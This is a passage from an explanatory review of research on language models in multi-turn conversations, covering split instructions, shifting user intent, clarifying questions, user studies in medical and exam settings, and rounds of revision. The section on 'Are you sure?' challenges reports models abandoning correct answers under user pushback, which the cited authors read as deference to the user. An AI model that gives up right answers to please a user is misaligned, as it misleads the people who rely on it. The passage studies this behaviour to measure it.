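The other two tasks were writing captions for tables and summarising documents. Across all six tasks, splitting the instruction lowered scores by an average of 39%. Joining the pieces back together kept about 95% of the full score, so the pieces contained nearly all the necessary information. The scoring also favoured the split form, because a model could answer several times and needed to be right only once. Stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 lost about the same share of their scores as small ones.

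The number of pieces mattered little. When the researchers cut 31 instructions into anything from two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable with just two. Translation scores, however, didn't fall when the text arrived two sentences per turn, presumably because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of an earlier one.

### Lower ability and lower reliability

A lower average can mean that a model can no longer solve some tasks, or that it now solves them only some of the time. To distinguish the two, Laban and colleagues compare the ten runs of each instruction. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%.

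In the paper's example, two models each average 60% on ten instructions. One always solves the same six and never solves the other four, so it is perfectly reliable. The other solves nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten, so nobody can predict whether a particular run will work. Results from the split conversations looked more like the second model's.

These measures are rather imprecise for tasks with only right and wrong answers. An instruction that a model solves in three of ten runs still gets an aptitude score of 100, so a fall from ten successes to three counts entirely as lost reliability. Even so, the result means that the models could solve most of the tasks at least some of the time, and that starting again has a fair chance of working.

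Making the models less random didn't solve the problem. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the model got the full instructions at once. When the instructions were split across a conversation, unreliability stayed at about 30 points, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Tiny differences in wording still occur at that setting, and an early one can change the rest of the conversation.

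### Where a conversation goes wrong

One of the failed conversations involved a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, and a problem about the calories in some baked goods. The problem came in six pieces, and the right answer was 85,000.

1. In the first turn, the user gave only the general question. Instead of asking for details, the model made some up and described four pastries that had nothing to do with the problem.
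2. Over the next turns, the user supplied real facts, and the model understood them correctly.
3. By the fourth turn, the model was also updating the figures for its invented details, which made the calculation needlessly complicated.
4. At the end, the model had lost sight of the original request for a total. It gave the calories for the mini blueberry muffins alone, which was half of the calculation.

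Across all the programming and maths conversations, models that first proposed a complete answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored 31 on average, compared with 64 for those that waited until the last fifth. Nobody controlled when the models answered, so part of this difference may come from the kinds of problems they tend to wait on.

Models also built on their wrong answers instead of discarding them, and each new attempt tended to be longer than the last. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from full instructions. Models were most likely to lose details from the middle of a conversation. In the summarising task, which added two new documents at each turn, 20% of the citations in the eighth summary were to documents from the eighth turn, compared with 8% each for the second and third turns.

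Scores were lower when replies were longer on five of the six tasks, probably because longer replies contain more assumptions. This may be why the two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and these two wrote replies about a third longer than the other models did.

### How much the model's own replies matter

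Repeating the facts at the end of the conversation only partly helped. On the four tasks in the table, GPT-4o averaged 59.1% in split conversations and 76.6% when a final message restated everything the user had said. That message contains the same information as the concatenated form, on which GPT-4o scored 90.9%. Most of the remaining 14-point gap must therefore come from the earlier conversation, which was still in the model's context. Restating the facts at every turn raised the score to only 65.3%. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new chat with everything in one message.

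In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They replaced every earlier reply in completed split conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with right and wrong answers, accuracy rose from 69% to 75%. Of the 595 original failures, 303 became successes, while 195 of the 1,329 original successes became failures.

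Replacing the replies raised the average score across all six tasks and five models by 2.7 points, about a seventh of the gap between full and split instructions. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 15 points. Replacing the replies removes useful work along with the mistakes. Scores rose by 22 points for commands to other software but fell by 13 points for programming, where an earlier draft is often worth keeping.

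Some of these answers might have changed on a second attempt anyway. Li and colleagues tested this on 40 conversations in which one model, Qwen3-14B, had done badly. Replacing the earlier replies raised the score 36 points more than simply trying again did, so those replies contributed heavily to these failures.

They also replaced single replies in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 64% of the conversations, at least one of these changes improved the score, but each conversation got about six tries, and some of those would have succeeded by luck. Most of the changes (58%) made no difference. The harmful replies were about as likely to come early as late, so a chat program couldn't solve the problem just by dropping the oldest or newest replies.

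### The gap in newer models

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* repeats the comparison with 414 of Laban and colleagues' tasks. Its eight models averaged 91.7% on single messages and 55.4% when the same task arrived over several turns. Unlike Laban and colleagues, it scores only the final reply, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The four newest models did as follows (single message → several turns):

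| Model | School maths | Python programs | Database queries | Commands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% → 77% | 96% → 93% | 94% → 43% | 87% → 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95% → 65% | 97% → 88% | 94% → 42% | 95% → 51% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97% → 73% | 99% → 99% | 99% → 42% | 98% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% → 56% | 98% → 95% | 93% → 36% | 94% → 38% |

In programming, the gap has almost disappeared for three of these models. The database results look odd, though. Five of the eight models, ranging from a fairly small open model to Claude Sonnet 5, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 queries over several turns. Models of such different strength are unlikely to score so similarly by chance. Something else in the set-up, such as how the simulated user words the pieces, may be limiting the score. The paper has no concatenated condition that could rule this out.

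The size of the gap also depends on the choice of tasks. Li and colleagues measured a gap of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna across Laban and colleagues' six tasks, while the figures in the table average about 30 points. This may be partly because Li and colleagues include captions and summaries, where scores start low and have less room to fall.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), GPT-5.5 scored 99% on school maths problems given in a single message and 96% when the user held back two details. Its score fell to 80.5% when the user also corrected two details and switched tasks twice. An everyday example of such changes is a user who first looks for a restaurant in New York, changes that to Brooklyn and then asks for a table. The researchers built the conversations backwards from problems with known answers, so that the last request always matched the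 original problem.

Switching tasks lowered scores the most. GPT-5.5 scored 87.5% after two switches alone, compared with 97% after two corrections. On other material, the full mix of changes lowered its score from 80% to 71% for database queries, from 65% to 57% for web research and from 86% to 80% for software repair. Three other models scored zero on software repair, but some of these failures occurred because a model, such as GPT-5.1, used up the 100 actions allowed per turn.

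Part of the difficulty is working out what the user currently wants. Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current request after each turn. It was right 98% of the time when the user had added two details and 82% of the time when the user had switched tasks twice. After task switches, GPT-5.5 scored 65% on database queries. Spelling out the current request at every turn raised its score to 75%, still below the 80% it reached on single messages.

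### Changes the user rejects

People often consider a change and then decide against it, which should leave the answer as it was. In an example from *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, a user asks for the price of four bags, asks about buying two instead, and then decides to stick with four. The right answer is still $300, but many models did worse after exchanges like this. The eight models averaged 47.4% after a rejected change and 49.9% after an accepted one, compared with 55.4% when the user never suggested a change.

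Even when the user only asked two questions about an existing requirement and proposed no change, the average fell to 51.0%. The drop grew with repetition. In a test of four models, four rounds of such questions lowered scores by 8 points, and four rejected proposals lowered them by 21.

When a rejected change caused a new error, the final answer contained the rejected content 60% of the time. The models seem to treat whatever the user has mentioned as if it still applies. Accuracy also fell, from 91.7% to 84.2%, when a proposal and its rejection appeared in a single message, so turn-taking doesn't fully explain the effect.

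### Assistants that look things up

Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer, and a conversation can also make that search worse. Handa and Azad tested this in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), using ten models, seven search methods and 750 questions that require combining several facts. They scored each answer by how well its words matched the correct answer.

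Splitting the question across messages lowered scores by 11.7% when the search used everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. Without any documents, the same models' scores fell by 17%, so looking things up raised the scores but didn't remove the gap. Results also varied more from run to run, with unreliability up by 47%.

Handa and Azad distinguish two kinds of failure. Sometimes rewording the question leads the search to the wrong documents. Other times the search finds the right documents, but the model fails to combine facts from different turns. Repeating the user's earlier messages almost closed the gap for some search methods. Laban and colleagues, who tested repetition without a search, saw less improvement.

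Low scores in long conversations may have causes other than the conversation itself. In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models on 490 situations in which a user's requirements build up or conflict. In one, a beginner's spreadsheet gradually grows into a business system, and the user then asks for a schedule to finish it in a couple of months. The model should say that this is no longer realistic. The models passed between 43% and 60% of the situations, but they might also have failed many of them if the user had given all the requirements in a single message.

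### Training the gap away

A model that can solve a problem given in one message already has the necessary ability, so it can serve as its own teacher. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) uses this idea in a two-stage training method. In the first stage, the model learns from example conversations to hold back its answer, or ask for what is missing, until it has all the details. This tends to make it too hesitant. In the second stage, one copy of the model reads all the details in a single message, while another receives them over a conversation. Training then moves the second copy's probabilities for each word of the final answer closer to those of the first.

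Five small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, received this training on school maths. They reached 92% to 100% of their single-message scores, closing 75% to 100% of the gap. They also largely kept their ability to answer single messages. With a little more training, they recovered most of what they had lost on database queries and commands to other software.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* applies a similar method to users who propose changes, with smaller gains. The average score of its four models rose from 40.3% to 51.1%. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, went from 34% to 52% on conversations without proposed changes, compared with 73% on single messages. Some results got worse, mostly by one or two points. The largest fall was in maths problems after rejected changes, where Qwen3-8B went from 38% to 23%.

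Training can therefore remove most or all of the gap for a small model on a task it was trained on. None of these experiments shows whether the same training works on the largest models, or in conversations less orderly than the simulated ones. Real users may never supply some of the details.

### Asking "Are you sure?"

A user who doubts an answer can add a turn that contains no new facts, just "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong". This helps if the model corrects its mistakes and hurts if it abandons right answers. As in the checking rule, let *q* be the share of first answers that are wrong, and let *d* be the share of those that the model corrects when challenged. Let *f* be the share of right answers that it gives up. Accuracy starts at 1 − *q*. After the challenge, it is

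(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) + *qd*

so the change in accuracy is

*qd* − (1 − *q*)*f*

Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and, when challenged, corrects half of its wrong answers and gives up a tenth of its right ones. If it is challenged on 100 answers, it corrects five and gives up nine, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. This happens even though the model is five times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, because it starts with nine times as many right answers.

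A challenge improves accuracy overall only if *q*, the share of the model's answers that are wrong, is larger than *f* ÷ (*d* + *f*), which is about 17% in this example. Here *d* is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects when challenged, and *f* is the share of right answers that it abandons. A more accurate model is less likely to meet this condition. If 2% of its answers are wrong and a challenge corrects half of those, the challenge lowers accuracy if the model abandons more than about 1% of its right answers.

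Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, provide the counts needed to work out these rates for four models. The two researchers, from the company TELUS Digital, used 200 difficult maths and reasoning questions. After the model's first answer, they tried "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" separately, with no hint about what might be wrong:

| Model and challenge | Wrong at first (*q*) | Wrong answers corrected (*d*) | Right answers given up (*f*) | Change in accuracy |
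| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro, "Are you sure?" | 15.5% | 23% | 1% | +2.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, "You are wrong!" | 15.5% | 35% | 8% | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, "Are you sure?" | 34.5% | 14% | 7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, "You are wrong!" | 34.5% | 16% | 71% | −41 |
| GPT-5.2, "Are you sure?" | 33.5% | 9% | 54% | −33 |
| GPT-5.2, "You are wrong!" | 33.5% | 16% | 23% | −9.5 |
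| Llama 4 Scout, "Are you sure?" | 63.5% | 9% | 8% | +3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, "You are wrong!" | 63.5% | 14% | 19% | +2 |

When challenged, no model corrected more than about a third of its mistakes. The models differed far more in how many right answers they gave up, which depended on how the challenge was worded in ways that are hard to predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 held firm when asked whether it was sure and mostly gave in when told it was wrong, while GPT-5.2 did the reverse. Llama 4 Scout improved under both challenges, mainly because it started with so many wrong answers.

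Saadat and Nemzer see Claude's collapse as deference to the user, which training on human ratings may encourage. They cite Anthropic research in which raters sometimes preferred an agreeable wrong answer to a right one. That explanation fits Claude better than GPT-5.2, which changed its answers more often after a mild question than after a flat contradiction. The experiment had no neutral follow-up, such as a request to answer again, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed if the user had expressed no doubt.

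A changed answer can still be a useful warning, as long as the user doesn't simply accept the new one. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 72 questions and from a wrong answer to a right one on 6.

Users can also ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. Saadat and Nemzer had each model rate its confidence from 1 to 100, then added the rating to its score if the answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score, 69.0, which they take as a sign that its confidence matched its accuracy. But a model with the same accuracy that always claimed 100% confidence would also have averaged 69.0, so users can't tell from this score when to believe Gemini.

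### Doubt compared with new information

Asking "Are you sure?" can at best make the model recheck the information it already has. That may be enough to catch an arithmetic mistake, but it can't supply a missing fact. If the tenant asks whether the model is sure about thirty days, the model still hasn't seen the lease, so any new number would be another guess. For errors caused by missing facts, *d* is close to zero.

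A message with new information has a different effect. In Tack and colleagues' maths conversations, GPT-5.5 lost only two points when users corrected details they had given earlier. In the *Seq@K* experiments, models solved far more of the specialised tasks when they received feedback between attempts than when they made the same number of fresh attempts.

In both cases, however, the information was correct. Saadat and Nemzer didn't test specific objections, right or wrong. A tenant who misreads the lease and insists on ninety days also gives the model specific information, but the model can't check it unless the tenant pastes in the clause.

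## What people tell the assistant and what they take from it

Unlike a simulated user, a real person has to decide what to type, often without knowing which facts matter, and then what to keep from the reply. The tenant's letter could go wrong at four points:

1. What the user knows: the tenant has never read the notice clause, so neither side of the conversation has the sixty days.
2. What reaches the model: the tenant has read the clause but asks only for "a letter ending my lease".
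3. What the model replies: the tenant types in the clause, and the model still writes thirty days.
4. What the user adopts: the model writes thirty days but adds a note that the lease may require more. The tenant copies the letter and skips the note.

A test that gives the model the whole lease and grades its letter would catch only the mistake in the model's reply. A model that passes could still leave the tenant with the wrong date in any of the other three ways.

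### Exam questions asked through a person

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) measured how much a model's score changes when a person answers the questions by chatting with it. They took 396 questions on maths, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, the collection of exam questions that Bowman and colleagues also used. They collected answers from people alone, from two models alone (GPT-4o and the weaker Llama-3.1-8b), and from people chatting with one of the models. The full dataset contains 7,336 conversations, and the analysis uses those of the 650 people in the main study.

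Each person answered three questions unaided and nine with the chat, and earned ten cents per right answer. In the direct-to-AI condition, the chat was available as soon as a question appeared. In the answer-first condition, people had to answer each question on their own before opening the chat. Everyone had to send at least one message per question but could otherwise use the chat as they liked.

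When the researchers pasted whole questions into the models, including the answer options, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama on average. The gap shrank when people used the models, to 9 points in the direct-to-AI condition and 5 points in the answer-first condition.

Some of this shrinkage could happen without any misunderstanding, because people who know an answer can get it right with either model. Suppose people answered 40% of the questions from their own knowledge and copied the model on the rest. If the models differed equally on both sets, the gap would shrink from 25 points to 15. The smaller gap in the answer-first condition fits this explanation, since people who have just worked out an answer can stick with it, like the vets who committed to a diagnosis first.

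The wording of people's messages also mattered. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o label the conversations and found that only 34% followed the pattern of a benchmark test, in which the person asks the question almost word for word, the model answers, and the person submits that answer. In the rest, people commonly asked a related but different question, often without a detail needed to solve the problem.

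One of the questions is which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not round to 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. Someone who leaves out the options and asks which numbers round to 500 should get the answer 450 to 549. That reply is correct, but the person still has to compare it with the options to find 559.

To see where errors came from, the researchers looked at questions that a model alone had answered correctly in all 50 attempts but that a person using it got wrong. There were more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o. In 36% of them, the model gave the right answer but the person submitted a different one. In the rest, the model gave either a wrong answer (21%) or no clear answer (43%). Llama gave the right answer in only 23% of 116 such conversations.

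In 69% of these failures with GPT-4o, the person's first message was not a close copy of the question. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that rewording caused many of the errors. They are probably right, but many successful conversations must also have started with a reworded question, so we can attribute less than 69% of the failures to wording.

Some people also reached the right answer on questions that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of these conversations (49% with GPT-4o, 43% with Llama), the model gave the right answer. The person's wording may have helped, although some of these successes must have been luck. In about a tenth, the model started with a wrong or unclear answer and improved during the conversation. In the rest, the person chose the right option without getting it from the model, which happened more often with Llama.

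These rescues raised scores more with the weaker model, since it made more mistakes for people to catch. People using GPT-4o scored lower than GPT-4o alone on 57% of the questions and higher on 15%. People using Llama scored lower than Llama alone on 39% and higher on 44%.

However, people clearly did better with the chat than alone. In the answer-first condition, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using it and gave up 10% of their right ones. A company choosing between two models should still be careful with benchmark scores, because most of GPT-4o's advantage disappeared when people used it.

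### Medical scenarios and the public

An Oxford-led experiment found much larger losses. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 adults in the UK on ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

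Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The study randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. The control group mostly used search engines or went straight to sites they trusted, such as the National Health Service website. Each group provided 600 answers.

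The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition, first when it received the whole scenario and then in its conversations with participants:

| | Model alone | In conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of scenarios when working alone and mentioned one to participants in about 69%, but participants listed one in less than 34.5%, whichever model they used. The larger drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of participants who used a model.

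The scoring probably exaggerates the fall from 95 to 35. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so an answer that named more conditions had a better chance. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model answering alone could easily name more.

Participants were also poor at choosing among the suggestions they received. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

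People did somewhat better at choosing a course of action. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time on average. Participants who used them chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message left out information the model needed. Participants added symptoms later in seven of these, sometimes because the model asked. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully answer. One participant held back a detail and later used it to test the model's suggestions.

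The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as more details arrived. In another, it gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but only one got the correct advice to seek emergency care. The other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

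When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Scenarios that were hard for the simulated patients were no more likely to be hard for real ones. Tests with simulated users are therefore a poor guide to which facts people will leave out and which suggestions they will ignore.

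The participants were not ill and had to pick out the important symptoms from a text that included irrelevant details. Someone with real pain may describe it better and read the reply more carefully, or may panic and do worse. The models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with members of the public and current models, so we don't know how much a better model would help.

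The closest newer work tests models without human users. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) partly repeated a different evaluation, in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. They object to that evaluation's exam-style prompts, which forced the model to answer with a letter and prevented it from asking questions. They gave five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both exam-style prompts and messages written the way patients write. The patient-style messages are closer to everyday use, but someone still has to decide in advance what the imaginary patient mentions.

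According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the ChatGPT Health evaluation also found that the advice in borderline cases often changed when family or friends in the scenario played down the symptoms, mostly towards less urgent care. A patient who types "my husband thinks it's nothing" may think of it as background, but it can change the advice the model gives.

People with medical training can get much more from an assistant. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial with 68 participants. Students who used a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Their training may have helped them describe the cases and recognise a good suggestion. But the trial used different cases from the Oxford experiment, so we can't attribute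 the whole difference in results to training.

### Assistants that interview the user

Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study in which doctors made an initial diagnosis for each of 80 new patients after reading the referral letter and taking a history. That diagnosis matched the final one in 66 cases.

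An assistant can do the same by asking clarifying questions about the user's needs before it answers. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SymptomAI* with 13,917 Fitbit app users who described their own symptoms. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a Google assistant. One let the user lead the conversation, as most chat assistants do. Two worked from the standard questions that doctors learn to ask, and two chose their own questions.

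For 517 participants who had reported a diagnosis from a clinician, doctors checked whether the assistant's list of five possible diagnoses included it. The list did 77.5% of the time for the versions that asked standard questions and 72.1% for those that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the four versions that asked questions were 27.6% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. If that is a relative increase, the user-led version's list included the diagnosis about 59% of the time.

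This is good evidence that users leave out information they could easily have given. Unlike the Oxford experiment, the study involved people with real symptoms, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much in their illnesses. But Breda and colleagues graded the assistant's list, not what the user took from it. In the Oxford experiment, most of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, and better questions may not reduce that loss.

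People also seem to like these interviews. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed a health question of their own with both an ordinary Gemini model and a version trained to ask for context. Participants rated the version that asked as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation. In earlier interviews, participants valued the questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns. Screen layout may also have influenced the ratings, because the version that asked appears to have shown the best answer so far in a separate column.

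### Questions before writing a document

Clarifying questions can also help with tasks that have no right answer. In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, Tix (2024) asked 65 people to request short documents, such as a letter or an email. A model asked each person three questions and then wrote two versions, one using the answers and one using only the original request. Across 71 responses, people preferred the version based on their answers 41 times, preferred the other 25 times, and had no preference five times.

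People could then ask for changes to either version. In the 36 responses where they did so, they preferred the version based on the answers in 18 and the other in 13. The difference was no longer statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that revising a document can make up for not asking questions first. The sample had halved, and the share preferring the version based on the answers, among those with a preference, had only fallen from 62% to 58%. However, its lead on which version was more useful as it stood nearly vanished, from 40 against 22 to 13 against 12.

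The two versions differed in more than the questions. For the version based on the answers, the model was also told to write a high-quality document with "creative original insights", which could have improved the result on its own. Participants could probably also tell which version contained their answers.

Some of the benefit may come from thinking about the questions. About three quarters of the participants agreed that answering made them consider their request in new ways. Tix found that they valued thought-provoking questions more than requests for simple details they could easily fill in, such as a name. A question such as "Does your lease say how much notice you must give?" could send the tenant to a document they hadn't thought to read. That would help at the first step, where the user doesn't yet know the fact.

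### Training a model to ask

Ordinary training does little to encourage a model to ask questions. It mostly rewards one reply at a time, and a full answer looks more helpful than a question even if it rests on a wrong guess. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a short program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, though the user asked for neither. A better reply would first ask how the user wants to split the text.

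Their method rewards each reply for what happens later in the conversation:

1. The model writes several possible replies to the same message.
2. For each reply, another language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns.
3. A formula scores the resulting conversations. It adds a score for completing the task to another model's rating of the interaction, then subtracts a penalty for length.
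4. Training makes the replies that led to higher scores more likely.

For a reply *m* in a conversation with goal *g*, the reward is the average score over its simulated continuations:

reward(*m*) = average of [success(*g*) + interaction rating − length penalty]

A question scores zero on immediate success, but it can still receive a high reward if the answer leads to a better program two turns later.

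Wu and colleagues applied this method to Llama-3.1-8B. In simulated conversations, one trained version solved 16.5% of difficult maths problems, compared with 11.0% for the original model and 12.5% for the original model when instructed to ask questions. On programming tasks, the trained version scored 13.0%, compared with 9.3% for the original and 11.0% for the original with the instruction. Training worked better than the instruction, but most of the problems remained unsolved.

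In another test, on questions about short texts, the trained model asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o. But it also asked more often when the question was clear, answering directly only 72.3% of the time, compared with 95.6% for GPT-4o. If asking needlessly is as bad as failing to ask when necessary, the trained model does better only where more than about 38% of questions are ambiguous. The real threshold is probably lower, because a needless question usually takes the user a few seconds to answer, while a wrong guess can spoil the result.

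In a test, 201 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight turns with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or a trained version. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4% sooner. They rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10 in 56.9% of cases with the trained model, compared with 39.3% with the original. People using the model that was only instructed to ask questions took the longest, and one complained that it asked the same things "over and over". The trained model also sometimes asked for information it already had.

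Participants rated their own documents, and nobody else graded them blind. The ratings show that people enjoyed working with the trained model and were pleased with the result, but not that the documents were better or had fewer errors.

### How questions affect the reading of the answer

Answering the assistant's questions can also make people less careful with its reply. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people, who each worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as renting a flat or buying a smart lock. Half the participants received the assistant's recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

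Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a personal preference. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose to install it themselves or have someone do it. The assistant asked about two of the three parts. Its recommendations always followed the participant's answers, but two of the three recommendations each participant saw broke a fixed requirement. A participant who wanted to install the lock themselves might be shown one they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive.

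The participant's request, which the researchers had written in advance, already stated all the requirements, and the requirements stayed on the screen. So nothing got lost on the way to the model, and participants could find each error by comparing the recommendation with the list beside it. The results were:

| | No questions | With questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
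| Time spent evaluating it | 81.0 s | 60.4 s |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Recommendations followed by a written request | 54% | 40% |
| Faulty recommendations whose error people named | 38% | 30% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. The times don't include answering the questions, and people who had already thought about two parts of the decision may have read faster. But they also reported less need to double-check. They felt the assistant understood them better and were more satisfied with it, although they didn't trust it more in general.

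People were most likely to miss errors in the parts of a recommendation that the assistant had asked them about. They accepted 60% of the recommendations with an error in those parts, and named the error in 23% of cases. When the error was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about, they accepted 43% and named the error in 37% of cases. People who got no questions accepted 39%, so nearly all of the extra acceptance concerned topics that had come up in the questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people regard such a topic as settled, or that a paragraph that follows their stated preference looks well considered. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

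Reduced care doesn't fully explain the rise from 39% to 52%. When the assistant asked no questions, it had to guess people's preferences, and some people sent back a faulty recommendation because they disliked an option rather than because they had noticed the error. People made requests about preferences after 18% of the faulty recommendations when the assistant asked no questions, and after about 11% when it did. Better-matched recommendations gave people less reason to send them back, so people rejected fewer errors by accident.

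Noticing an error did not always lead people to act on it either. At the end, the researchers explained each planted error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants had left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the error, and in 90% of those where they had only suspected a problem. After hearing the explanation, some may have overstated what they had noticed, but others probably decided that a problem they had seen wasn't worth asking the assistant to fix. They also had little to gain from asking, since the experiment ended without a reply from the assistant.

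The assistant already had all the requirements, so its questions could help it match people's tastes but could not prevent the planted errors. The experiment therefore measures a drawback of asking questions without one of the main benefits. If an assistant asks the tenant whether the letter should sound formal or friendly, the tenant may feel understood and send a friendly letter with the wrong notice period. Asking what the lease says about notice can prevent that error.

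We can estimate how large that benefit has to be. If *p* is the share of answers that are right and *o* the overreliance rate, the share of all answers that are both wrong and adopted is

(1 − *p*)*o*

In this experiment, *o* rose from 0.39 to 0.52 when the assistant asked questions. At these rates, an assistant that is right 80% of the time without questions would lead to 7.8 adopted errors per 100 answers (20 × 0.39). If questions raised its accuracy to 85%, the number would still be 7.8 (15 × 0.52). Questions therefore reduce the number of adopted errors only if they prevent more than a quarter of the wrong answers.

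In the Fitbit study, the versions that asked questions gave about 40% fewer wrong lists than the user-led version if the reported gain is relative, or about 50% fewer if it is in percentage points. Either reduction would be enough if people react to a list of diagnoses as they do to a plan for buying a lock. No experiment has measured both effects on the same task.

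## Whether several rounds of revision improve writing, code and ideas

A press release, a program or an idea for a study can be good in many ways, so the assistant's first version can usually be improved. In experiments on such work, asking for another version helps a lot when the request specifies what is wrong with the last one. Asking only for something "better" rarely helps much, and doing so over many rounds can ruin the draft.

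### What a request can add and what it can damage

A revision request can give the model something new: a goal ("the landlord is a friend"), a constraint ("one page at most"), a fault the user has found, or a test result, such as the error message from a program. "Make it better" supplies none of these, so the model has to guess what the user dislikes. If it rewrites the whole text, it may also make worse the sentences that were already fine.

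Suppose a tenant's lease requires sixty days' notice, but the tenant's draft letter, dated 1 March, gives thirty days and a move-out date of 31 March. If the tenant asks the assistant to "make it better", the new version is warmer and better organised, but it still says 31 March because the tenant hasn't given the assistant the lease terms. It also adds a promise to have the flat professionally cleaned, which the tenant never offered. If the tenant instead explains that the lease requires sixty days and asks the assistant to correct only the notice period and move-out date, the new version should say 30 April. The tenant can then compare the two letters to check that nothing else has changed.

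Suppose a draft has *n* faults, and a round of revision fixes a share *d* of them and adds *a* new ones on average. The next version then has

*n*(1 − *d*) + *a*

faults, which is an improvement only if *n* is larger than *a* ÷ *d*. Say a vague request fixes a tenth of the faults and adds 0.3. A draft with ten faults improves to 9.3, a flawless one gets worse, and after enough rounds both end up with about three. If a specific request fixes half of the faults and adds 0.1, the number settles at 0.2. So the same request can improve a bad draft and spoil a good one, and the results of an experiment depend partly on how good the first version was.

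### Adding a chat window

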